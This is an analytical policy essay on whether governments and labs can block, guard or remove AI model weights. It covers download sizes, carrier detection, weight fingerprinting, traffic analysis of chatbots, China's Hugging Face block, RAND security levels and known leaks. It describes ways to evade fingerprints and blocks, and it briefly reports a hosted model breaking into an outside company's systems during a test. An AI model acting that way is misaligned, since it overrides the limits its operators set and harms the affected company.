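Suppose a government orders its carriers to stop people from downloading a particular model. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes (GB). A home connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) can download that in about 11 hours, and a connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) can do it in 67 minutes. Someone who doesn't want to attract attention can spread the download over 30 days, at an average of 1.5 Mbit/s.

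Real files are somewhat bigger than 4 bits per parameter would imply. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model with just over a trillion parameters, is a download of more than 600 GB, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number of parameters, and Hugging Face lists a copy at 1.56 terabytes (TB), or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The figure is above 4 because a 4-bit format also has to store scaling factors, and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Users can shrink the file further. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* describes a version at about 2.5 bits per parameter, which would be roughly 875 GB.

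| File | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | Average rate over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 1.5 Mbit/s |
| Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits (estimate) | 875 GB | 19 hours | 2 hours | 2.7 Mbit/s |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 4.8 Mbit/s |

These downloads are large but not unusual. A film in 4K uses roughly 15 Mbit/s, or nearly 7 GB an hour, so a household that watches two and a half hours a day downloads about 500 GB a month. Downloading Kimi K3 over a month takes about as much bandwidth as one ordinary high-definition stream, though the download runs day and night. Restoring a full one-terabyte laptop disk from an online backup also means downloading a terabyte. Companies that copy data between cloud data centres routinely move far more than that.

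The file may never pass through the user's own internet connection. Few people own a machine that can run Kimi K3, so most would rent one and download the weights straight to it. The rental company would receive the file, and the user's carrier would see only the small amount of traffic from questions and answers. A user could also carry the weights on a portable drive, as Cubans do with films.

### What a carrier can see

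The destination is the most useful signal. Unless the user goes through a proxy, a carrier can see that a connection goes to Hugging Face, though not which model it is for. A carrier that blocks the site to stop one model also blocks all the others. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of repositories on the site at 2.9 million.

A carrier can tell from the volume of data that a transfer isn't web browsing, but not whether it is a model, a film collection or a backup. Very few large downloads are models, so if the carrier cut off everyone above some limit, almost all of them would be people who weren't downloading one.

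A carrier could learn more from exact sizes, because encryption barely changes the length of a file. Moonshot split Kimi K3's weights into 96 files. The first is 2.34 GB, and most of the others are 16.6 or 17 GB. If a user downloaded them in order, each over a separate connection, a carrier could in principle look for that series of sizes, which few other downloads match. But many download programs fetch several pieces at once, which makes the series harder to detect, and anyone can repack the files into different sizes. Alternatively, 96 people could download one file each, and none of them would use more data than about two and a half hours of 4K film.

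Proxy sellers may know more than carriers do about how much data a person transfers. Habib and colleagues found that Chinese proxy sellers, known as "airports", typically sell plans with a data limit and track how much each customer has used. Police who seized a seller's records could identify and question the customers who had used more than a terabyte, but the records would not show what those customers had downloaded.

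The *apparent randomness* of the data is almost no help in identifying weights. A network could immediately recognise unencrypted weights, because files in safetensors, the usual format, begin with a readable list of the names and shapes of the model's parts. Encryption hides that list and makes every byte look random, but it does the same to a film or a company's accounts. The filter that Wu and colleagues studied would have allowed a download from a repository anyway, because such downloads use TLS, which the filter let through.

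### Matching the file itself

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file, and it can identify that file exactly. The common SHA-256 method produces 256 bits, however large the file is. Identical copies have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. A carrier can't calculate a file's hash from encrypted traffic, because each connection uses a new key and so turns the same file into different bytes. Only someone who holds the file can check its hash, such as a repository, a cloud company or an investigator with a seized disk.

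A list of banned hashes would find unaltered copies with practically no false alarms. The trouble is that people alter weights all the time for ordinary reasons:

- *Conversion* puts the same weights into a format that another program can read. The numbers may stay the same, but their order and the labels around them change.
- *Quantisation* rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. If the allowed values are 0.05 apart, for instance, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. Most of the numbers in the file therefore change slightly.
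- *Fine-tuning* trains the model a little further on new examples, which nudges the weights. A very light fine-tune may leave the new model almost identical to the old one, but with a different hash.

A model's files can stop matching a list of hashes even when nobody is trying to evade detection. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026. By August 14, the American chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) had published its own quantised version so that customers could run the model on its chips. A government with a list of Moonshot's hashes would have missed NVIDIA's version.

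Newer tests check for similarity between models instead of an exact match. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, takes small samples from a model's weights and compares them with samples from 37 well-known base models. It chooses the positions by a fixed rule, so it reads the same places in any two models of the same shape. It then calculates the *cosine similarity* of the two sets of samples, which is close to 1 if their values rise and fall together and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of the open-weight model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with three other measures. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB file and takes about two minutes on a laptop.

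In a scored test on real models whose developers had documented their origins, modelDNA picked the right parent for all 13 models and wrongly linked none of 107 unrelated pairs. That is impressive, but the test was small. Zero errors in 107 tries is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3 per cent, and 3 per cent of Hugging Face's repositories would be more than 80,000. The tool found no match for a model whose developers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48. An evader can also defeat most of its measures by shuffling the weights without changing the model's answers.

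Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, deal with that kind of shuffling. Each block of a modern language model contains a grid of weights, *W*<sub>in</sub>, that passes data to a set of hidden units, and another, *W*<sub>out</sub>, that brings the results back. An evader can reorder the hidden units as long as both grids change to match. If *P* is the reordering, the new grids are *PW*<sub>in</sub> and *W*<sub>out</sub>*P*<sup>−1</sup>, and a direct comparison with the old ones fails. But the product of the two doesn't change:

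*W*<sub>out</sub>*P*<sup>−1</sup> × *PW*<sub>in</sub> = *W*<sub>out</sub>*W*<sub>in</sub>.

Thakur and Khoury therefore compare the products. They first subtract a pattern along the diagonal that training produces even in unrelated models. On 45 pairs of small language models, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, even when the researchers had quantised a model or deleted up to 70 per cent of its weights. The method also correctly identified which three of ten public models with the same design as Meta's LLaMA-2 were descended from it. However, the small models had about 30 million parameters each, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Kimi K3, and the test works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same width.

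Neither test can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. The new model inherits abilities but no weights, so Thakur and Khoury count it as unrelated. That classification is right for a dispute over who copied whose file, but wrong for a government that wants to keep certain abilities out of circulation.

*TokenPrint* (2026) describes a test that runs the model instead of reading its file. It gives a model 250 fixed questions and compares the words with the highest probability at a late stage of the model's calculations. Copies quantised to 4 bits scored between 0.82 and 0.85 against their originals, but two different models in the comparison group scored as high as 0.81. Because these scores are so close, a test like this is better at suggesting which models to investigate than at proving where a model came from.

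All these tests could help a repository or an investigator recognise a renamed model. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. The tests don't help a carrier, because it has neither the file nor the running model.

### The rhythm of a hosted model

Encrypted traffic from a hosted model reveals more than a file download does. The model produces its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most services send each token, or small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready. The sizes of the encrypted messages therefore follow the lengths of the tokens, and the gaps between messages depend partly on how long the model took to produce them. In a file download, the server sends full packets as fast as the connection allows, so the sizes and timing of the packets reflect the network rather than the contents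 of the file.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how much that rhythm reveals. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to 28 hosted models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money-laundering conversations. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for the final test, to check that the classifiers weren't just memorising.

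For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Most of this accuracy came from message sizes. Scores for Google's and Amazon's models were lower, between 71 and 84 per cent, perhaps because Google sends tokens in larger groups.

McDonald and Bar Or then considered a case in which only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that a spy could catch a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. But the experiment used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions for each model, so it could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, five out of six flagged conversations would be unrelated to the topic. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, also warns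 that the projections are based on limited data.

The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to fix it, and others never replied. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds a random amount of meaningless text to each message to hide the token's length. In a test of one model on Microsoft's service, this lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Microsoft considers the remaining risk impractical to exploit, since a modest loss of accuracy matters a lot when the target is so rare. Sending tokens in groups of five also helped with most models. Mixing in fake messages helped too, but doubled or tripled the traffic.

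A censor might care more about which model someone is using than about the topic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten small open-weight models on their own server and recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7 per cent of the time without using any addresses. In a separate comparison, the pattern of bursts alone gave 94 per cent accuracy, while total volume and direction gave 30 per cent. Random guessing would have given 10 per cent.

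The task would be much harder on a real network. The classifier only had to choose among models it already knew, and it never had to tell a chatbot from a video call or a game. Rewording the prompts cut its accuracy from 93 to 70 per cent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved AI use inside companies, adds that an observer needs equipment on the network path and separate training for each provider, and gets only a probability that can't be tied to a particular user. Even so, chatbot traffic gives a censor clues that a file download doesn't, and the censor can also watch the same user day after day.

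### China's block on Hugging Face

China has already blocked Hugging Face, the world's main repository of weights. In late 2022 and 2023, Hugging Face was trying to expand in China. It opened a WeChat account and started a blog in Chinese, and its China lead spoke at a government-sponsored conference in Shanghai. On May 8, 2023, a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, reported that Hugging Face wouldn't load. Service soon came back, but it had stopped again by September 12. L-Squared, in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, describes how a Beijing engineer tried to get it restored. He ran network tests, concluded that China had imposed the block, and spent weeks phoning and emailing government offices, which passed him around. He told China's cybersecurity emergency centre that training models had become almost impossible. His posts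 about these efforts drew 1,000 upvotes before Zhihu blocked them.

Hugging Face confirmed in October that its site had accessibility problems in China. *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes a spokesperson as saying there was "not much we can do against government regulations for now". The site hosted more than 365,000 models at the time.

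The authorities never gave a reason for blocking Hugging Face. China's rules on generative AI, which had come into force on August 15, required many services open to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Hugging Face let anyone try out models that had met neither requirement. Data from GFWeb, a project that dates the firewall's blocks, suggest that censors were concentrating on tools that generate content, such as image and video editors (Chiu, 2024). Political material may have played a part too. While the site was blocked in China, it removed several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. L-Squared suggests that the government also wanted developers to move to Chinese platforms.

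Developers could get round the block in several ways. Researchers at universities and companies often had lawful VPNs. Others used HF-Mirror, a site that copies Hugging Face and describes itself as a public-interest project for AI developers in China. Once a user changes one setting, Hugging Face's own download program fetches everything from the mirror. pyVideoTrans, a video translation program, used the mirror by default, and MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets* explains how to select a mirror with one line of code. But the mirror could be slow and unreliable, and pyVideoTrans warned of failed downloads and limits on how many requests a user could make.

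ModelScope, the domestic alternative, had existed since November 2022. Its owner, Alibaba, said that by the end of July 2023 it had more than 1,000 models, 2 million developers and 45 million downloads. It was far smaller than Hugging Face, and L-Squared notes that Chinese companies were reluctant to put their models on a competitor's site. Since then it has become a normal place to publish models. For example, Moonshot's page for Kimi K3 links to both ModelScope and Hugging Face.

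The block probably stopped mainly beginners and people working alone, who had no reliable VPN and some reason to fear using one. The authorities had recently taken three years' salary from a Chinese programmer for working through a VPN. The block also made it harder for curious people to try an unregistered chatbot on Hugging Face's website. In the forum thread *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, people in China later reported losing access to the separate address where the site hosts such demonstrations, though nobody in the thread had measured this properly.

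The block didn't keep weights away from the people who build AI. One commenter on Zhihu had predicted that China would "inevitably be behind", but by July 2026 Kimi K3 ranked third in an independent test of overall ability, and Chinese models had made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The block may still have done harm, since Chinese developers might have done better without it.

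The state probably never wanted to stop these transfers. HF-Mirror advertised its address openly, and software manuals repeated it. The state could easily have added the address to the firewall's blocklist or sent the police after the operator. Other rules did more to control what the public could use. Draft requirements from 2023 would have barred companies from building public chatbots on unregistered models, which meant nearly everything on Hugging Face, regardless of where the companies got the files. This fits a government that wanted to supervise what ordinary people could ask a model while leaving its engineers free to work.

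The state has not tried to stop weights from leaving either. Xinhua, a state news agency, presented the downloads from a site that China blocks as a national achievement. In November, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same site. The model is well above the reported 2-trillion-parameter threshold for export limits that Beijing had proposed a month earlier, but People's Daily celebrated it as the largest open-source model in the world in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

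The episode therefore doesn't show how well China could keep a model out if it tried, but it does show that the operator of a mirror has to get each file across the border only once. After that, every user in the country can download it without going through the firewall. A government determined to keep a model out would have to find and remove those domestic copies, and its border equipment couldn't help with that.

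## Can weights be kept in, or taken down once a copy is out?

A secret model has to leak only once before others can copy it without the developer's help, just as the operator of a mirror has to get a file into a country only once. Until the leak, the developer holds every copy and knows where each one is. Afterwards, a government has to look for copies on machines it doesn't know about, many of them abroad.

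### Guarding the only copies

Weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who obtains the weights pays only to run the model, which costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, according to RAND.

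Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's design, and many employees need to know it. But the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and few employees need to read them directly because most can work through software that sends the model questions and returns its answers.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It then described five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

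| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | All copies on a few monitored systems; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder; two independent layers of security |
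| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection; eight independent layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top intelligence agency. Some also insisted that a company had to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

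The limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on the weights being large. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take nearly 12 days to leave, so the guards would have time to notice. Each chatbot user needs far less bandwidth than that, since the answers are mostly text, but a service with millions of users sends out a lot of text in total. RAND reports a heated debate about whether such limits work and how much they would harm ordinary use.

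### How well laboratories do it

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from 2026, puts them at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run on some systems. It also limits outgoing data, but it does this in the network, while SL4 calls for limits built into the hardware.

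These are outsiders' judgements, and companies publish too little for anyone to check them. The lack of any publicly known theft by a state is weak evidence that none has happened, since a spy agency would keep quiet about copying a model.

Anthropic seems to think SL3 is too low. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its 2026 safety policy, names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets July 2027 as the target for most of a long list of security improvements. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years, but by October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It still says it can't promise any particular level of protection against future attackers.

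In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has begun to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements for data centres.

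The most dangerous files may be ones the public never hears about. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that companies keep versions of their models without safeguards for testing and research. It argues that these versions need stronger protection than the models on sale, and that a company can't give them that protection until it has a full list of them.

A breach at Anthropic shows how much easier it is to recover from unauthorised access to a model than from the theft of its weights. A few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to Anthropic's API and used models without permission, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody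 took any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, cutting off their access would not have recovered the copies.

### What a guarded file can't prevent

Even perfect security at one company protects only that company's model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the know-how behind a model is harder to contain than the model itself, because it exists in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give it away in a conversation. The paper also cites a finding that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power.

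Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a Chinese developer publishes a model of similar ability, that ability becomes public even if the American weights stay secure. Security at the developer therefore delays the spread of the ability by perhaps a year, unless every other developer with a comparable model also keeps it private.

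Whether developers release their weights depends largely on their governments. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging Chinese policy under which developers would publish basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones to a security review and keep the most sensitive inside China. But *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have been predicting a clampdown since January 2025, and the releases have continued.

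The United States has a gap at the same point. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that broke into an outside company's systems during a badly configured security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and the review wouldn't have covered it. The exclusion seems backwards, because a provider can fix a hosted model after release, while a review of an open-weight model is only useful before the weights are published.

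### LLaMA and miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on February 24, 2023. It shared the weights with researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a download in which each user also sends pieces of the file to others. A torrent has no central server, so no host can take it down.

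Meta kept giving researchers access and sent copyright notices to websites that helped people get the files. GitHub, for instance, removed a popular download script. The notices made the weights a little harder to find, but volunteers were compressing them, which made them much easier to use. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the largest model from 130 gigabytes to about 33. On March 10 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that could run compressed versions on an ordinary laptop.

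In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to question how it had assessed the risks of the release. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. The leak may have had little to do with that decision, but by then Meta no longer had much of a restriction to defend.

Meta had given every approved researcher a complete copy, so a single careless researcher could leak it. If 1,000 people receive a file and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it, a leak is about 99.3 per cent likely. A developer can avoid this risk by first letting researchers use the model on the developer's own servers, which is one form of the staged release that Casper and colleagues discuss. But researchers who need to examine or alter the weights can't do so under this arrangement.

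The second well-known leak came from a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed its answers resembled those of a private model from Mistral, a French developer. On January 31 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had built it by further training Llama 2.

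The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a file. A watermark may deter a customer who expects to be caught, but it can't bring the file back, and Mistral didn't seem to try to retrieve it. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, and users then converted the model into other formats.

RAND cites press coverage of both leaks and counts at least one as the permanent loss of a leading model. In both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders, so neither provides much evidence about how well a laboratory can guard weights it never shares. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists more recent lapses at Anthropic, including the accidental publication of a programming tool's source code, but none in which weights were lost.

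### When a host removes a model

Civitai is a website where people share models that generate images. Many are small add-on files that adapt a general image model to depict a particular person or style. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people, which people had often used to make sexual images of women without their consent.

Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. They had organised the effort on Discord, a chat service. The job was easy because the files are small. If each is 100 megabytes, 5,000 of them total 500 gigabytes, about a third the size of Kimi K3.

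The ban stopped casual visitors to Civitai from coming across models of celebrities or less famous people while browsing. 404 Media counted the files that moved, but nobody seems to have measured how many people kept using them.

Hugging Face could have caught many of these uploads, at least for a while. Civitai lists a hash for each file it hosts, so a shared list of hashes for removed models would have identified exact copies without anyone guessing what the models were for. The uploaders could have evaded the list by altering each file slightly, but only if they knew about it and made the effort. When a host bans files on its own, they mostly move to a competitor.

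Britain has gone further with models made to produce child sexual abuse images. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such images with AI. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a model built for this purpose, punishable by up to five years in prison. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and the House of Lords was still considering amendments in early 2026.

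The offence covers anything "made or adapted" for creating the images, so a general image model stays legal even though someone could misuse it. This narrow definition avoids most of the collateral damage of a broader ban. The offence also lets police bring a charge if they find a prohibited model on a suspect's computer, even if the suspect has deleted every image.

The possession offence can't remove copies held abroad, and an offender who keeps the file on an encrypted drive may never be caught. Its advantage over removal from a website is that someone who moves a banned model to another host still faces prison for possessing it, even though they have escaped the first host's rules.

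### What copyright enforcement has measured

Film and music companies have spent more than 20 years trying to remove copies of files from the internet, and economists have measured some of the results. The most useful study here is *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), by Danaher, Hersh and colleagues. It examines three rounds of court-ordered blocking in Britain, which covered The Pirate Bay in May 2012, 19 sites in late 2013, and 53 sites in November 2014.

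The researchers had records of the websites a panel of British internet users visited before and after each block. They compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who hadn't. Suppose visits to paid film services rise by 20 per cent among the first group and by 10 per cent among the second. The extra 10 percentage points are the estimated effect of the block, because anything else that made those services more popular should have affected both groups. A further check is that, if the block caused the difference, heavy users of the blocked sites should have changed their habits more than occasional users.

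Blocking The Pirate Bay alone didn't increase the use of lawful services. Its users moved to other pirate sites or to VPNs. After the 2014 round of blocks, however, people who had used the blocked sites pirated less, used lawful subscription services 7 to 12 per cent more, and took out more new subscriptions. The 2013 round had similar effects.

The researchers conclude that a government has to block many sites at once, because users can easily replace one blocked site but may give up looking if dozens are blocked. Those who gave up on piracy could turn to a lawful service like Netflix, which offered a large catalogue for a few pounds a month. Otherwise, they would have had to buy films one at a time or go without.

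Part of the difference between 2012 and 2014 may come from Netflix's growth. Netflix had opened in Britain only about four months before the Pirate Bay block, and by 2014 it was better known and had more to watch. Comparing users with non-users removes that growth from each year's estimate, but not from a comparison between years. The film industry has also funded the Carnegie Mellon centre where two of the researchers worked, though they reported the failed block as well as the successful ones.

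Most piracy continued despite the blocks. A 2016 working paper by three of the same researchers estimated that the 2014 round of blocks cut visits to the blocked sites by about 90 per cent, but the affected users' total piracy by only 22 per cent.

Studies of host shutdowns also have mixed results. When American authorities closed the file-hosting service Megaupload in January 2012, digital film revenue at two studios rose by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent, according to a study of 12 countries by Danaher and Smith (2014). But Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) found that the closure of kino.to, a German streaming site, reduced piracy only briefly. Most of its users soon turned to other unlicensed sites. The audience was then spread over more sites, so closing another one would have achieved less.

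For AI models, the equivalent of the 2014 round would be removing a model from Hugging Face, ModelScope and their mirrors at about the same time, and stopping companies from selling access to it. Most users would still have good lawful alternatives, including hosted models and other open-weight ones. A company that chose the banned model because it was cheap would probably switch if the best alternative cost only a little more.

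Film pirates could switch to a lawful service, but someone who wants a model without safeguards in order to commit a crime has no lawful substitute. These actions also didn't make films impossible to obtain. The 7 to 12 per cent rise was valuable to Netflix because each extra subscriber brings in money, but a similar shift would be of little help to a government trying to keep one dangerous file from a few hundred people.

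### Whom would a ban stop?

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Just Security, an American journal of national-security law and policy, 179 AI companies sent a letter urging it not to, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei wrote that he didn't think such bans were useful.

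The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that a ban would stop only "legitimate American companies and researchers". Once weights are public, he says, people around the world share them within minutes, and bad actors abroad would simply download the files.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quotes Peng and disagrees. He also opposes a general ban on open models, but he wants to outlaw individual models that fail a safety review. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these companies are all subject to American law. Banning a dangerous model, he argues, would drive it underground, where ordinary users would find it as unattractive as stolen credit cards. He adds that governments still outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images, though some people break those laws.

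If the aim is to reduce widespread use, MacCarthy has the better argument. A company that secretly runs a banned model has to hide it from its customers, its auditors and any employee who might report it, and few would take that risk to save money on software. For a government worried about dependence on foreign models, the loss of these lawful users is the purpose of the ban, though Peng treats it as a sign of failure. The disruption would still be considerable. According to Just Security, two major AI coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have already built models from China's Zhipu into their products.

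Cloud companies are also a less complete chokepoint than MacCarthy suggests. A cloud company that offers a banned model as a service can withdraw it in a day, but one that rents out bare machines doesn't normally know what its customers run on them. To find out, it would have to rely on their promises or inspect their files with tests like modelDNA, which many customers would object to. A group with its own chips doesn't need a cloud company.

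If the aim is to keep a model from a few determined people, Peng is mostly right, at least once the weights are public. Peng's "minutes" is a slight exaggeration for the largest models. Kimi K3 takes three and a half hours to download at 1 gigabit per second, though a data centre with a connection 100 times as fast could download it in about two minutes. No government could investigate a model and issue an order within even three and a half hours.

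But Peng is wrong that a ban would stop only the law-abiding. Would-be criminals with little skill or patience might also give up if every well-known site removed the download and no company would run the model for them. A ban could therefore reduce common crimes such as fraud and harassment while doing almost nothing to stop a skilled gang or a foreign army.

MacCarthy's comparison with guns is weak because police who seize a gun take it out of use, but if they seize one copy of a model, people can still use the others. Child abuse images are a better comparison, since people can copy them as easily as model weights. But nearly every government bans those images, so a host that refuses to remove them has few safe places to go, and governments have no such agreement on AI models.

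MacCarthy accepts that the difficult cases lie outside American jurisdiction. He proposes cooperating with China on the most dangerous models and making safety reviews a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give Beijing a reason to take part. Cooperation will be hard while China gains so much from publishing weights. Cheung and Wang write that open weights help China make up for a shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers models to design for.

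An agreement would have the best chance if it covered models that Beijing also considers too dangerous to release. The policy that Cheung and Wang describe would keep those models inside China, though for China's own reasons. Each government would have to trust the other to restrain a handful of developers before they publish. That is a lot to ask, but it is more realistic than expecting the governments to find every copy afterwards.

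## How well do restrictions on hosted AI services hold?

A developer that keeps its weights private doesn't have to track down copies, because it can refuse any request. But it's hard to know whom to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, but many people there use them anyway.

A user can lose access to a hosted model because their government bans it or because the provider won't serve their country, which is called geoblocking. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. That year China told its big technology companies not to offer ChatGPT, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024). OpenAI won't serve China, Russia or Iran, among others, and Anthropic excludes China and Russia, so people in China face both kinds of restriction.

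A government can filter its own networks and prosecute sellers, but it can't inspect the accounts of a foreign provider, which sees every request and payment. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, writes that the Chinese government isn't especially motivated to stop its developers from using advanced American models. Anthropic is very motivated, but it has to work from outside the country and can't send police after a seller in Shanghai.

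### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It saw no legal basis for collecting such data in bulk to train models. OpenAI complied by blocking visitors from Italy and restored the service on April 28 after responding to the authority's concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 programmers on GitHub. They compared output in Italy in the four working days before the ban with output in the four after it, then subtracted the change in Austria, France and Spain. The study of British piracy blocks used a similar method to compare users with non-users.

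Overall, the ban had no detectable effect on whether a programmer produced anything on a given day. Italian programmers were about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request), but the evidence for this weakens after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Less experienced programmers, defined as those with accounts from 2017 or later, had more of their proposed code accepted during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down, though they can't rule out that ChatGPT was just distracting them.

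A year earlier, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, by the same economists (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), had reported a much larger effect, with Italian developers' output falling by about 50 per cent in the first two working days after the ban. That figure covered only software releases, which are rare, by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4 per cent. Broader measures of output did not change significantly. The 2024 paper replaces the earlier one, so the 50 per cent figure is no longer a reliable estimate.

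Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that the ban immediately reduced Italian developers' productivity by 8.7 per cent. *Beyond Code* also notes that evasion makes such estimates too low. If a fraction *c* of users evade a ban and lose nothing, the average loss is (1 − *c*) times the loss among everyone else. For example, if half the users had evaded this ban, an average fall of 8.7 per cent would mean a fall of 17.4 per cent among the others.

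Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for direct signs of evasion. They used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on a 0-to-100 index. The gap faded over the next three days. The number of Italians using Tor bridges, the unlisted relays that are harder to block, was nearly 10 per cent higher than expected over the week, while use of ordinary Tor relays barely changed.

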